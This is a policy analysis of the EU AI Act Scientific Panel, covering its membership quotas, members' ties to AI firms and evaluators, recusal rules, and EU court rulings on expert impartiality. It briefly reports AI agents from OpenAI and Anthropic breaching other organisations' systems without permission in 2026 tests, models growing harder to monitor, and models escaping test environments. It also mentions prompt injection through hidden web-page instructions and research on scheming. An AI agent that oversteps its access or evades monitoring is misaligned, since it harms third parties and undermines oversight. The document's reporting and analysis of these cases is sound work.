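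It also left one of the 12 places for other nationals unused. With 48 EEA nationals and 12 others, one EEA member's resignation would have pushed the EEA share below four-fifths until a replacement arrived. With 49 and 11, five EEA members could resign without the share falling below that level.

### Passports and workplaces

Someone who works in the UK or the US can fill a seat that counts towards an EU country's quota. ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, lists Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as "representing Italy" and José Hernández-Orallo of the University of Cambridge as representing Spain. The word "representing" is misleading, because members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government. Mantas Mazeika, whom the Commission lists as Lithuanian, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit based in San Francisco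 (CAIS, 2026).

The rule also allows researchers connected to EU institutions to fill places for other nationals. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of three researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. The Commission lists them as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so they take up three of those places.

Nationality quotas do little to stop members from clustering at one institution. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined the panel. The five are nationals of Ireland, Italy, Spain, Austria and Finland, so they count towards five different quotas, and none takes a place reserved for people from outside the EEA. The panel's members chose one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. A cap on members from the same institution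 would address this concentration directly.

### Whether the quotas narrowed the pool of evaluators

The minimum of one member per country probably determined fewer than 16 appointments. Thirteen countries have two or three members, so the Commission would presumably have picked at least one person from each of them without the minimum. The other 16 countries have one member each, and some of those members would have won a seat in an open competition. Ireland's only member, for example, is the proposed chair.

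The four-fifths requirement had more potential to exclude evaluators, because METR, Transluce, FAR.AI, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute all have their main offices in the United States or Britain. But the requirement is based on nationality, so a Swede or a German who works for one of them counts as an EEA national. A rule based on workplace would have made such people compete for the 12 other places. One of those 12 places went unused, which suggests that the Commission was not turning away many outstanding Americans and Britons, unless it kept the place free as a margin.

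The cap of three per country is harder to assess. Seven countries reached it, including Germany and France, which have large research communities. A fourth German might well have been a better evaluator than the only suitable applicant from a much smaller country. The reserve list would help show whether this happened, but the regulation requires the Commission to publish only the names of appointees. Even anonymous totals from the list, by country and area of expertise, would show whether the cap kept out people with scarce skills.

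Zenner's worry about generalists has more to do with the breadth of the call than he acknowledges. The European Commission called all 60 members "world-leading" when it announced the appointments, but candidates needed expertise in only one of eight areas, some of which require no experience of testing frontier models. Almost any country can supply a good specialist in discrimination or risk assessment. The broad criteria made the quotas easy to fill and left the Commission little reason to use the exceptions.

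This matters little for most tasks, since a team usually has three members and the panel does not need 60 people who can test a frontier model. It matters more for alerts. If 25 specialists agreed that a model was dangerous, they would still have to persuade six colleagues, who might know much less about the evidence.

The quotas also make it harder to reject candidates with conflicts of interest from countries with few applicants. If one of ten good German candidates has a serious conflict, officials can choose another, but if the only good candidate from a small country has one, they must either leave that country without a member or accept the person with restrictions. The law allows them to leave the country without a member, because a candidate who is not independent does not meet the call's criteria and the country's minimum then no longer applies, but they would have to explain the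 decision to its government.

The same pressure can return during the term. If a country's only member leaves to join an AI provider, the Commission must aim for a replacement who preserves the panel's expertise, geographical representation and gender balance, but the reserve list might not include such a person.

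## Who was appointed and what ties they have

The Commission appointed people from outside the AI companies who can test frontier models, but several of them used to work at those companies or still need their cooperation. At least three of the 60 members have worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least three others are associated with organisations that evaluate models using access that the developers provide. Most members are academics, whose ties to industry are harder to count.

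### Where the members work

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. These categories exclude AI companies, as the independence rule requires. When the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June, it also listed industry among the members' fields of experience, alongside frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and societal impact. This is compatible with the rule, which bans a current job at a provider but allows a past one.

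"Most" of the 60 members being academics means that at least 31 are academics and at most 29 are not. The Commission's public list gives members' names and nationalities but not their employers, and a separate document contains their biographies and declarations of interests. Announcements and profiles by employers, research networks and the United Nations confirm a current post for 17 members, so the count below is partial. It includes each member once and puts anyone with a university post under universities, even if they also work elsewhere.

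| Main employer | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| University | 13 | Abate (Oxford), Bengio (Montréal), Cygert (Gdańsk University of Technology), de Rijke (Amsterdam), Del Ser (Basque Country), Fritz (Saarland), Heintz (Linköping), Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Pacchiardi (Cambridge), Jin (Toronto), Mouratidis (Essex), Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) |
| Research institute | 2 | Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) |
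| Third-party evaluator | 1 | Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| Other nonprofit | 1 | Mazeika (Center for AI Safety) |
| Not confirmed | 43 | |

Academics are almost certainly overrepresented among these 17 members. Ten of the names come from a single announcement by ELLIS, the European research network, and universities have press offices that publicise appointments. If the 17 were typical, with 15 at universities and research institutes, about 53 of the panel's 60 members would be academics, and the Commission could have written "nearly all" instead of "most". For "most" to be true, at least 16 of the other 43 members must be academics, so as many as 27 may not be. Any members who work mainly at a public body or a policy institute are among those 43.

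Six of the 13 members listed under a university also have a second employer, which the listing may not show. Mario Fritz works at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and Sebastian Cygert at NASK, a Polish national research institute. Zhijing Jin is also at the Max Planck Institute. Javier Del Ser works at TECNALIA, a Basque centre for applied research, and Maarten de Rijke at the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, a Dutch network that runs laboratories with outside partners, including companies. Yoshua Bengio helps lead the nonprofit LawZero.

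An applied research centre has more dealings with business than a philosophy department does, and a reader who saw only "University of the Basque Country" would not think to ask about those dealings. These second posts are not, however, evidence of a tie to a frontier developer.

### Counting ties to AI companies

A count of company ties needs clear rules, because the AI Act's definition of a provider is so wide that it could take in the members' own universities. The most informative count would cover only companies that develop general-purpose models. It would use the five years that the declaration form covers for jobs and research support, and would include a member under every type of tie that applied:

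- **Work:** a job, consultancy or advisory role at such a company, paid or unpaid.
- **Research money:** a grant from such a company to the member or the member's research group. Free model credits would go in a separate column, since many academics can get them.
- **Shares:** a current holding above the form's threshold.
- **Employer's ties:** a working relationship between the company and the member's employer, even if the member has signed nothing.

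The Commission publishes the individual declarations but gives no totals for any of these ties. Employers rarely mention grants in their announcements and never mention shareholdings. The figures below come from members' public careers, not their declarations, so they are minimums.

| Type of tie | Members identified | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Past work | 3 | Brundage and Hilton (OpenAI), Tuyls (Google DeepMind) |
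| Employer's ties | 3 | Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Gleave (FAR.AI), Wijk (METR) |
| Research money | Not known | |
| Shares | Not known | |

Of these six, only Marius Hobbhahn is among the 17 members with a confirmed current post. The other five are well known in the field for the affiliations shown, but the announcements used for the earlier count do not cover them, and some may have changed jobs since.

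Where ties are "not known", they may still exist. Companies fund a good deal of university research on AI, and it would be surprising if none of the 31 or more academics had received any of that money in five years.

### The evaluators

Hobbhahn is the clearest example of a member whose skill depends on cooperation with companies. He is chief executive of Apollo Research, which specialises in studying scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. He also leads Apollo's evaluation team, according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He previously did a PhD in machine learning and worked on forecasting at Epoch.

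Another profile, Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, describes how Apollo runs joint research projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and evaluates their models before release. Apollo's results appear in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, including those for four OpenAI models (o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6).

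Few people outside the companies have tested that many frontier models before release. This experience also creates a difficulty when the panel examines OpenAI or Anthropic. If a system card relied on Apollo's finding that a model rarely schemed, and the model later did something dangerous, a member from Apollo would be judging Apollo's work along with the company's, even if neither had paid the other.

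The question matters now because the panel's questions about loss-of-control incidents, its first known contribution to enforcement, concerned these two companies. The European Commission does not name the members who wrote the questions.

Apollo also has an opposing commercial interest, because it sells monitoring for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. Its product, Watcher, treats these agents as untrusted devices on a company's network and lets a security team see what each one is doing. Apollo would presumably gain customers if regulators concluded that coding agents were risky and needed close monitoring. At its special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed how well people can monitor models. The Commission would want Hobbhahn there for his knowledge of that subject, but his company also sells a product in the same area.

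If Watcher uses a model to decide which actions look suspicious, and Apollo offers it in the EU, then Apollo is arguably a provider of an AI system, and a literal reading of the implementing regulation would exclude its chief executive from the panel. If Watcher only applies fixed rules that a customer has written, it probably isn't an AI system. The Commission may have looked into this and been satisfied, or it may read the rule's closing words as exempting jobs that don't threaten a member's independence, as it seems to do for professors whose universities run chatbots.

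Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Both groups do their own research and also test models from the large developers. Their positions differ from Hobbhahn's in at least one important way, since METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there in 2026. The three should not be treated as a bloc. A member from METR might be well placed to question a company's use of Apollo's results, and vice versa.

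The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If a panel member works for such an evaluator, their employer may therefore be a candidate for evaluation work from the office the member advises. That would give the evaluator a reason to please the AI Office as well as the companies, and the independence rule doesn't cover this incentive.

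### Former company staff

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI, Jacob Hilton was a researcher there, and Karl Tuyls did research at Google DeepMind. All three held these jobs at some point in the five years the declaration form covers, so their declarations should list them.

Their experience differs by role. Someone who worked on policy knows how a company decides that a model is ready for release, and who can object. A researcher is more likely to know how training can go wrong and which test results to doubt. Both kinds of knowledge would help the AI Office write a request for information that a company cannot answer with generalities. Knowledge of training methods goes out of date within a year or two, while knowledge of how a company makes decisions may last longer.

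These three may or may not have kept shares in their former employers. How easily they could sell any shares depends partly on the type of company. Google's parent company is listed, so a former Google DeepMind employee can sell its shares on any trading day. OpenAI's former staff have depended on the company for chances to sell. If an official asked a new member to dispose of OpenAI shares, the member might not be able to do so quickly.

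Past employment is also weak evidence of whether a person is biased for or against a former employer. Some people leave a company on good terms and would go back, while others leave because they think it is careless. A declaration form records the job and its dates but not why the person left. In a small field, colleagues usually know the reason, so the AI Office could ask them.

### Researchers who work from outside

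Several members have found serious faults in AI systems without working for the companies that made them. In 2023, Sahar Abdelnabi, Fritz and other researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take over a chatbot that read the page. They needed only a publicly available product to do this. The weakness still matters for AI agents, which read far more untrusted text than chatbots did then.

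Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety helped create HarmBench, a standard set of tests for how well models resist attempts to make them give harmful help. Anyone can run the tests on a new model and compare the results with those of older models. This work is a good match for the panel's task of developing evaluation methods. A member who wrote a well-known test has some interest in seeing the AI Office adopt it, although the reward is mostly reputation.

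Other members have more conventional academic backgrounds. Haris Mouratidis directs the Institute for Analytics and Data Science at Essex, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). The university mentions no tie to an AI company, but this is weak evidence that he has none. A press office has no reason to list a professor's grants, so only his declaration can settle the question.

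Matthias Samwald, who was appointed to the panel, works at the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Vienna. MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026) presents his appointment as a continuation of the university's role in shaping EU rules on AI. He had chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Bengio chaired another group, and Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard were vice-chairs.

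At least four panel members therefore helped lead the drafting of the code that the AI Office now uses in its supervision. They know what each commitment was meant to achieve, which is valuable when a company claims to have met it. They may also be slow to conclude that the code was too weak. If a model caused harm even though its developer had fully followed the code, they would not be the best people to judge whether the code was at fault.

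### Shared workplaces, networks and donors

Ten members are affiliated with ELLIS, a network of researchers who keep their own employers. The ten work in the UK, Sweden, Spain, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and Canada. They may attend the same workshops and admire the same papers, but they do not share a budget. ELLIS presents the appointments as a sign of its standing in European AI research.

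Some members have a closer tie because they have shared a workplace. Three are at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and all three are also in the ELLIS group. Five are linked to the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo as current staff, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto as former members of the centre. Hernández-Orallo is in both groups, so ELLIS and the Cambridge centre together account for 14 members, or 23 per cent of the panel. Even if all 14 agreed on everything, which is very unlikely, they could not issue an alert or authorise a request for information by themselves.

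Close colleagues can more easily form a majority of a small team than of the full panel. If the Commission drew three names at random from all 60 members, the chance of getting at least two of the three current Cambridge staff would be 0.5 per cent. But it chooses people for their expertise. If it drew instead from a hypothetical group of 12 evaluation specialists that included all three Cambridge researchers, the chance would be 28 in 220, or about 13 per cent. In general, the fewer specialists a subject has, the more likely it is that close colleagues will work on the same task.

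People who know each other may also have heard about the panel through the same channels. *The European Commission Seeks Experts for Its AI Scientific Panel*, a post on a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, shared the 2025 call with readers who had a strong interest in AI safety. It summarised the independence rule as allowing no employment, consulting or financial interest, which is stricter than the final rule. Readers who owned shares in an AI company might have decided not to apply as a result.

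Members who have never worked together may still share a donor. A shared funder need not have a stake in AI. The Cambridge centre, for example, is named after the Leverhulme Trust, a charity whose wealth came from a soap business. It would be more concerning if a foundation that owned shares in Anthropic supported several evaluators on the panel. Members should name such foundations in their declarations, so a reader could use all 60 declarations to list the funders that several members share.

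The dispute over the United Nations' AI panel suggests how outsiders would react to such a list. The panel's preliminary report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press objected that naming donors does not manage their influence, and that the report left out the amounts. It also compared the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where the sharpest problem is governments' line-by-line approval of the summary for policymakers, rather than funding.

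The EU panel differs on both counts, because its fees come from public money and governments do not edit its advice. Any donors fund the members' employers instead of the panel, which makes them harder to identify.

### Bengio and the question of public positions

Bengio is probably the panel's most famous member. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-president of LawZero, founder of the research institute Mila and recipient of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

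Bengio, a member of the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel whose ties to donors Ahmed investigated. That role does not in itself give him a financial tie to those donors, and it is not a tie to a provider.

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an appeal for people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. The next day, the Scientific Panel held its special meeting on loss of control and self-improving AI, after which members suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. A lawyer for either company could ask whether Bengio can judge it fairly after urging its safety-minded staff to leave.

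A firm view of AI risk does not by itself make someone partial, and it would be strange to appoint an expert who had studied these models for years and had no opinion about their dangers. In 2023, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a short statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The October appeal goes further because it concerns the companies as well as the technology. If a member had instead urged safety researchers to join Anthropic because it was the most careful developer, many people would want that member kept away from a decision about Anthropic. It would be consistent to treat Bengio's appeal similarly when the question is whether a frontier company has behaved responsibly. The appeal is much less relevant to whether a model can help make a biological weapon, which test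 evidence can largely settle.

Bengio would probably not have to disclose the appeal on the declaration form, because the question on public statements covers opinions given on behalf of an organisation and he was writing as an individual. Only the open question at the end might cover it. The gap does little harm here because the appeal was widely read, but it would matter more for a less famous member who had said something similar to a smaller audience.

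If people follow Bengio's advice, the panel will have more candidates to choose from. The ban on employment has no waiting period, so a researcher who resigns from Anthropic satisfies it at once. But the people most likely to follow the advice are those who already distrust their employers. A future panel that recruited heavily from this group would know a great deal about the companies but might struggle to convince them that it was impartial.

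Bengio set up LawZero to develop AI that is safe by design. If LawZero released a system in the EU, its co-president could fall under the same ban as any other developer's staff, even though LawZero is a nonprofit.

Members' public positions may have their greatest effect on what the panel studies. At the meeting on 23 November, the AI Office invited members to propose topics for future work. A member who thinks loss of control is the main danger will propose different topics from one who worries about discrimination, even if both treat every company fairly. The November discussions covered both kinds of risk, so no single school of thought seems to have dominated the agenda.

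### How people received the appointments

Most of the published praise for the panel came from organisations with a member on it. ELLIS congratulated its ten researchers and wrote that their work would help scientific expertise shape policy at the highest level. CAIS, Mazeika's employer, said it was pleased, and universities announced their professors' appointments in similar terms. None of this is an independent judgement of the panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* largely followed the Commission's own description of the members.

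There has been little published criticism of individual members. The sharpest complaints about conflicts of interest that week concerned a non-member, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the engineering company Siemens. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported on 5 June that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had picked him to advise on industrial uses of AI.

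Siemens builds AI into its industrial products, so its staff would be ineligible for the Scientific Panel. Snabe's role is to promote the use of AI in industry rather than help enforce the law, and experience in a large company is an obvious qualification for it. Still, the contrast may have helped the panel, because journalists looking for a conflict of interest could write about a company chairman, whereas finding the panel members' ties requires reading 60 declarations.

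The two commentators who set out the clearest standards before the appointments would probably judge the panel differently. The Commission appointed third-party evaluators and early-career researchers, as Zenner had wanted. Because most members are academics, the panel may also include enough people without industry ties to satisfy Zenner, although only the declarations can confirm this.

ICCL, by contrast, had warned about captured academics and about think tanks that AI companies helped to establish. On that view, a university or think-tank post does not prove independence, so the Commission's statement that most members are academics is not reassuring. But the warning is too broad if it applies to every academic. ICCL would need evidence about particular members, such as a company grant that pays for most of a member's laboratory.

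The Commission addresses such concerns mainly through procedure. Each member signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment before starting work. These declarations bind the members, but readers cannot learn from them why the AI Office considered a given tie acceptable.

### How much frontier skill the panel has

How much choice the Commission had outside the companies depends on what counts as frontier skill. It had a wide choice if the term means the ability to find dangerous behaviour in a model that the public can use. Abdelnabi, Fritz and Mazeika have done such work from universities and nonprofits, and there are probably many others among the 43 members whose employers the count does not cover.

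If frontier expertise means experience with unreleased models, or knowledge of how a company trains and controls them, far fewer people have it. The six members identified as former company staff or as coming from evaluators make up a tenth of the panel, but they are likely to make up a much larger share of the members who have seen frontier models before release. If 15 members had that experience, for example, these six would be 40 per cent of them, and the true share could be higher because there may be more than six such members.

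The independence rule changed the form of members' dependence on AI companies more than it removed it. No member draws a salary from OpenAI, but some gained their expertise there, and others gained it through tests that OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to. This is still an improvement on appointing current employees. A company cannot fire a former employee for supporting an alert, and an evaluator who loses access to one company can keep working with the others.

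The panel members who now know most about unreleased models could have outdated knowledge by the time their terms end in mid-2028, unless the companies, or the AI Office using its legal powers, give them access to newer ones. A researcher who left a frontier company in 2024 has not worked on the models it trained in 2026, and an evaluator's knowledge stays current only while companies keep granting access.

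## Conflicts of interest in individual tasks and in court

The Commission can keep a panel member off a task because of a conflict of interest, but it does not have to tell the public. Panel members helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, and the Commission's public accounts do not say whether anyone stood aside. The panel's rules of procedure, which should cover such cases, do not appear to be public either. These gaps could make EU decisions harder to defend in court, because a company that challenges a decision for lack of impartiality does not have to prove that any expert was actually biased.

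### Assigning tasks

The panel's Secretariat consists of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Under Article 6 of the implementing regulation, the Secretariat must identify and manage potential conflicts of interest. Under Article 7, the Commission chooses the members for each task after consulting the panel's Chair. It considers expertise, availability, possible conflicts and security concerns, among other factors. It must also consult the members it has in mind, which gives them a chance to mention a conflict before the work begins.

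Because a conflict is only one factor among several, the Commission could still appoint a rapporteur with a tie to the company in question if nobody else had the necessary skill. The AI Office requests most tasks, helps choose who carries them out and helps judge whether those people have a conflict. The Joint Research Centre is a limited check on the AI Office, because both belong to the Commission. The Chair comes from outside the Commission, but the regulation does not provide for a substitute when the Chair has a conflict.

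A member who can no longer carry out a task effectively must notify the Commission, which then appoints someone else. A conflict that arises during the task, such as a new grant from the company under review, seems to fall under this rule, although its text does not mention conflicts.

The Commission has a firmer duty when it appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. Suppose a member is drafting the panel's advice on a Google model when the Commission asks the same person to test that model. If the Commission concludes that the testing could compromise the member's work on the advice, it must relieve them of the panel task. This duty covers only tasks the member already has, so it would not stop the member from voting on an alert about the same model six months later.

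The duty also does not cover contracts with a member's employer. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had quietly hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that AI models were evading human oversight. Hjalmar Wijk, a panel member, has worked at METR. If the panel had to assess work that a member's employer had done under such a contract, the Commission could treat this as an ordinary conflict of interest, but no specific rule would require it to release the member.

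Of the panel's tasks, alerts have the weakest initial check for conflicts of interest. Members may start preparing an alert whenever they like, so the Commission does not appoint the drafters and has no opportunity to assess their conflicts under Article 7. The Secretariat's general duty still applies, but the Secretariat may learn of the draft late. A company would also have more reason to contest an alert than any other panel work.

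### The missing rules of procedure

Article 8 of the implementing regulation requires the panel to adopt rules of procedure covering how members carry out tasks, how they vote, and how the panel applies the principles of independence and impartiality. The panel adopts the rules by majority, but only on a proposal from the Secretariat and with its agreement. Members who wanted a stricter recusal rule therefore could not adopt it over the Secretariat's objection.

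The rules must be available on a Commission website, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to be. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, does not include them, and the Commission's account of the 23 November meeting does not mention their adoption.

If the panel has already adopted its rules, the Commission is probably late in publishing them, because Article 12 requires it to do so without undue delay. If the panel has not adopted them, the regulation sets no deadline for doing so, but its members have been contributing to enforcement without a written recusal procedure.

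Two related bodies have moved faster than the panel on their rules. The Advisory Forum adopted its rules at its second meeting, on 16 November, according to Uuk. Two days later the AI Board, where Member States are represented, endorsed new rules to replace its existing ones. The Board drew on the Commission's standard rules for expert groups when it wrote its earlier rules, and the panel may do the same.

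The panel's rules will have to settle how recusal affects a vote, since otherwise standing aside will favour one outcome or the other, depending on the voting procedure. Standing aside from a vote on an alert counts against the alert. The rules probably cannot change this by leaving recused members out of the total, because Article 18 requires at least a majority of all members. In a silence procedure, a recused member who does not object helps the proposal pass.

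### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites the Euronews report.

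The panel held its special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. She told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the topics of the requests included security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

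The European Commission says the panel contributed after the special meeting, so members probably helped with a later round of questions. According to a press report summarised in Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information on the incidents and also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Some of these topics overlap with the work of members from third-party evaluators, and with the monitoring product that Apollo sells. If a member from an evaluator suggested asking Anthropic whether it gives outside testers enough access, they would be encouraging the regulator to push for something their employer wants, though it might still be the right question. The Commission credits the panel only with questions about the incidents, so there is no evidence that this happened.

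The Commission has not explained how it collected the questions. If it appointed a rapporteur and two contributors, it had to consider their conflicts first. If it invited all 60 members to send suggestions, it appointed nobody, and each member may have decided alone whether to reply. An open invitation does limit any one member's influence, since AI Office staff can choose among many suggestions.

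The companies' answers raise a more serious problem, because they may contain confidential details of how each company secures its models. When the panel asks a provider for information, only the rapporteur and contributors may read the reply. The AI Office sent these requests itself, so that restriction does not automatically apply. If the Office wants the panel's help with the answers, it will have to decide who reads them.

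A member can also have a conflict without writing or voting on anything. On 23 November, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on the priorities for which it needed scientific input. A member whose colleagues work inside one of the companies may have learned things that the company would like to know. The duty of confidentiality forbids the member from passing them on, but it would be simpler protection for the member to leave the room during that item.

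### Members whose employers test the models

Neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation specifies what should happen to a member whose employer tests OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the Commission, has dealt with similar ties for much longer. In its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023*, the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the main parts of the agency's 2016 policy on competing interests.

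Under that policy, the agency considers what kind of interest an expert has, how recent it is and what role the expert will play. Depending on the interest, restrictions may apply only while it lasts, for three years afterwards, or in some cases longer. They are stricter for chairs and rapporteurs than for ordinary members. Advising a drug company counts as consultancy even without a contract or payment, whereas the Scientific Panel's ban applies only where there is a contract.

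The EMA also treats firms that run drug trials or consult for the industry as pharmaceutical companies. By analogy, the staff of a paid AI evaluator would count as industry employees. The analogy is imperfect, because a contract research firm usually runs a trial that the drug developer needs for approval, while an evaluator such as Apollo looks for risks in a model. The analogy is stronger if the AI developer pays for the evaluation and decides what it covers.

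The table shows how a policy like the EMA's could apply to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The treatments are proposals because no published rule settles these cases.

| Member's tie | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employer tested a model involved in an incident | Stand aside from the whole task | The member would be judging the employer's work |
| Employer now tests other models from either company | Stand aside on both companies | The employer needs continued access, and the companies are rivals |
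| Employer tested their models within three years but has no current arrangement | May contribute but not act as rapporteur | The tie is weaker, but the rapporteur has the most influence |
| Member owns shares in either company | Stand aside on both companies | The outcome could change the value of the shares |
| Employer advises the Commission on loss of control | Stand aside when the panel assesses that advice | The member would be judging the employer's work |

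A member whose employer depends on Anthropic as a client may have reason to be lenient with Anthropic and hard on its competitor OpenAI. Recusing members only from questions about their employer's client would therefore not be enough.

This approach would remove some of the panel's most experienced people from its most urgent work. The panel could probably manage without them when writing questions, since a university security researcher can ask whether a test network was properly isolated. Their absence would matter more when the panel assessed the answers, because spotting an evasive answer may take experience of how these companies run their tests.

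The EMA's policy offers a partial remedy by letting experts with a current financial interest in the industry appear as "expert witnesses". On the panel, a member from Apollo or METR could explain to the three people handling the task how models tend to escape test environments, answer their questions, and leave before they discuss the case. The team would have the member's knowledge without giving the member a say in the conclusion, though a witness can still mislead by leaving things out.

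### What the public can see

Nobody outside the Commission and the panel can tell whether members with conflicts recused themselves in October and November. Article 12 of the implementing regulation requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's opinions, with exceptions for confidential material, but does not mention recusals or the names of the members who worked on each task.

EU medicines law is stricter on this point. Experts at EMA meetings must declare any specific interests that could affect their independence on agenda items, and these declarations must be available to the public. The panel could achieve much the same by naming in each meeting report the members who left and the item they missed.

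A reasonable objection to publishing recusals immediately is that if a member with a known tie to one company stood aside, outsiders could guess that the company was under investigation. In such cases, the Commission could delay publication until the investigation was public. The objection no longer applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Commission has announced that it questioned them.

### Objective impartiality and the Hopveus case

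Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially. An institution must be free of actual bias or prejudice (subjective impartiality) and must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias (objective impartiality). Because of the second requirement, an institution can breach the right even if the expert it relies on is fair.

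In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this standard to outside experts. D & A Pharma, a French company, wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA's committee on human medicines gave a negative opinion in October 2019, and the company asked it to reconsider. The committee consulted a specially formed group of experts and issued a second negative opinion in April 2020. The Commission refused authorisation that July.

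The company objected to two members of the expert group, whom the judgment calls Expert A and Expert B. Expert B was principal investigator for the European Phase III trial, a large, late-stage trial, of AD 04, another treatment for alcohol dependence. A principal investigator leads or coordinates a trial that industry starts or sponsors. Expert A consulted on individual medicines for two other drug companies, Lundbeck and Janssen.

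The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, dismissed the case in 2022. It reasoned that the group had reached its conclusions collectively, neither expert had led the group, and the company could not point to any biased statement. It also found that the two medicines did not compete, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for people who wanted to stop.

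The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning on appeal. It held that a company does not have to show what a particular expert said or did. The group's discussions were confidential, so D & A Pharma could not have obtained such evidence.

The Court also held that adopting an opinion collectively does not cure a member's conflict of interest. The group's opinion could decisively influence the EMA's opinion and, through it, the Commission's decision. Any member, not only the chair, might considerably influence the discussion. A member with a conflict would have helped shape the text before the group agreed on it, and outsiders would still have good reason to doubt it. The Commission relied on earlier judgments in which collective decision-making had been enough, but those cases did not involve conflicts from a person's outside activities.

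Leaving before the vote would not have solved the problem either. The EMA's policy let a principal investigator join discussions of the "relevant medicinal product" but not the final deliberations and vote. The Court ruled that the agency could not use this provision to admit someone running a trial of a rival product, because the trial's sponsor could gain considerably if the EMA rejected the competing medicine. The Commission's guidance for panel candidates lists abstaining from votes as a possible restriction, but that would probably be too weak for a member with a serious tie to a rival.

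The Court accepted that expertise can be scarce. The EMA has broad discretion to balance impartiality against the need for the best scientific advice, and that need can justify somewhat looser restrictions. But the agency may not use the goal of having as many experts as possible available as a pretext for inadequate restrictions. The Commission would face the same limit if it argued that only people with ties to AI companies understood frontier models.

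ICCL's 2024 letter cites the case as a successful challenge over impartiality, which is only partly right. The Court set aside the lower court's ruling on impartiality, but it annulled the refusal of Hopveus on a different ground. The EMA had promised in its published guidelines to consult its standing psychiatry group if an applicant asked, but it consulted the specially formed group instead.

The Court found that the General Court had compared AD 04 and Hopveus too narrowly, because a doctor might move the same patient from one to the other. It did not finally decide that the two products were rivals. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), states outright that a member of the group had a conflict of interest.

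The Court annulled the decision because an EU body generally has to follow the rules it publishes for its own conduct. Once the Scientific Panel's rules of procedure are public, a company could probably challenge a decision on the ground that the panel had ignored its own recusal procedure.

### Employees of institutions with commercial links

An earlier case concerned conflicts of interest that arise through an expert's employer. In 2018, the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a cancer medicine from the Spanish company PharmaMar. Two of the experts the EMA had consulted worked for a university institute connected with a hospital. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that met the EMA's definition of a pharmaceutical company. In 2020, the General Court treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal.

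Germany and Estonia appealed, and in June 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in their favour. Estonia had told the judges that its only university hospital employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, at most 100 of 20,900 employees did. According to the Court's summary of the ruling, *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment* (2023), excluding everyone at such hospitals could create a shortage of specialists. People who work for the commercial unit or collaborate with it remain excluded.

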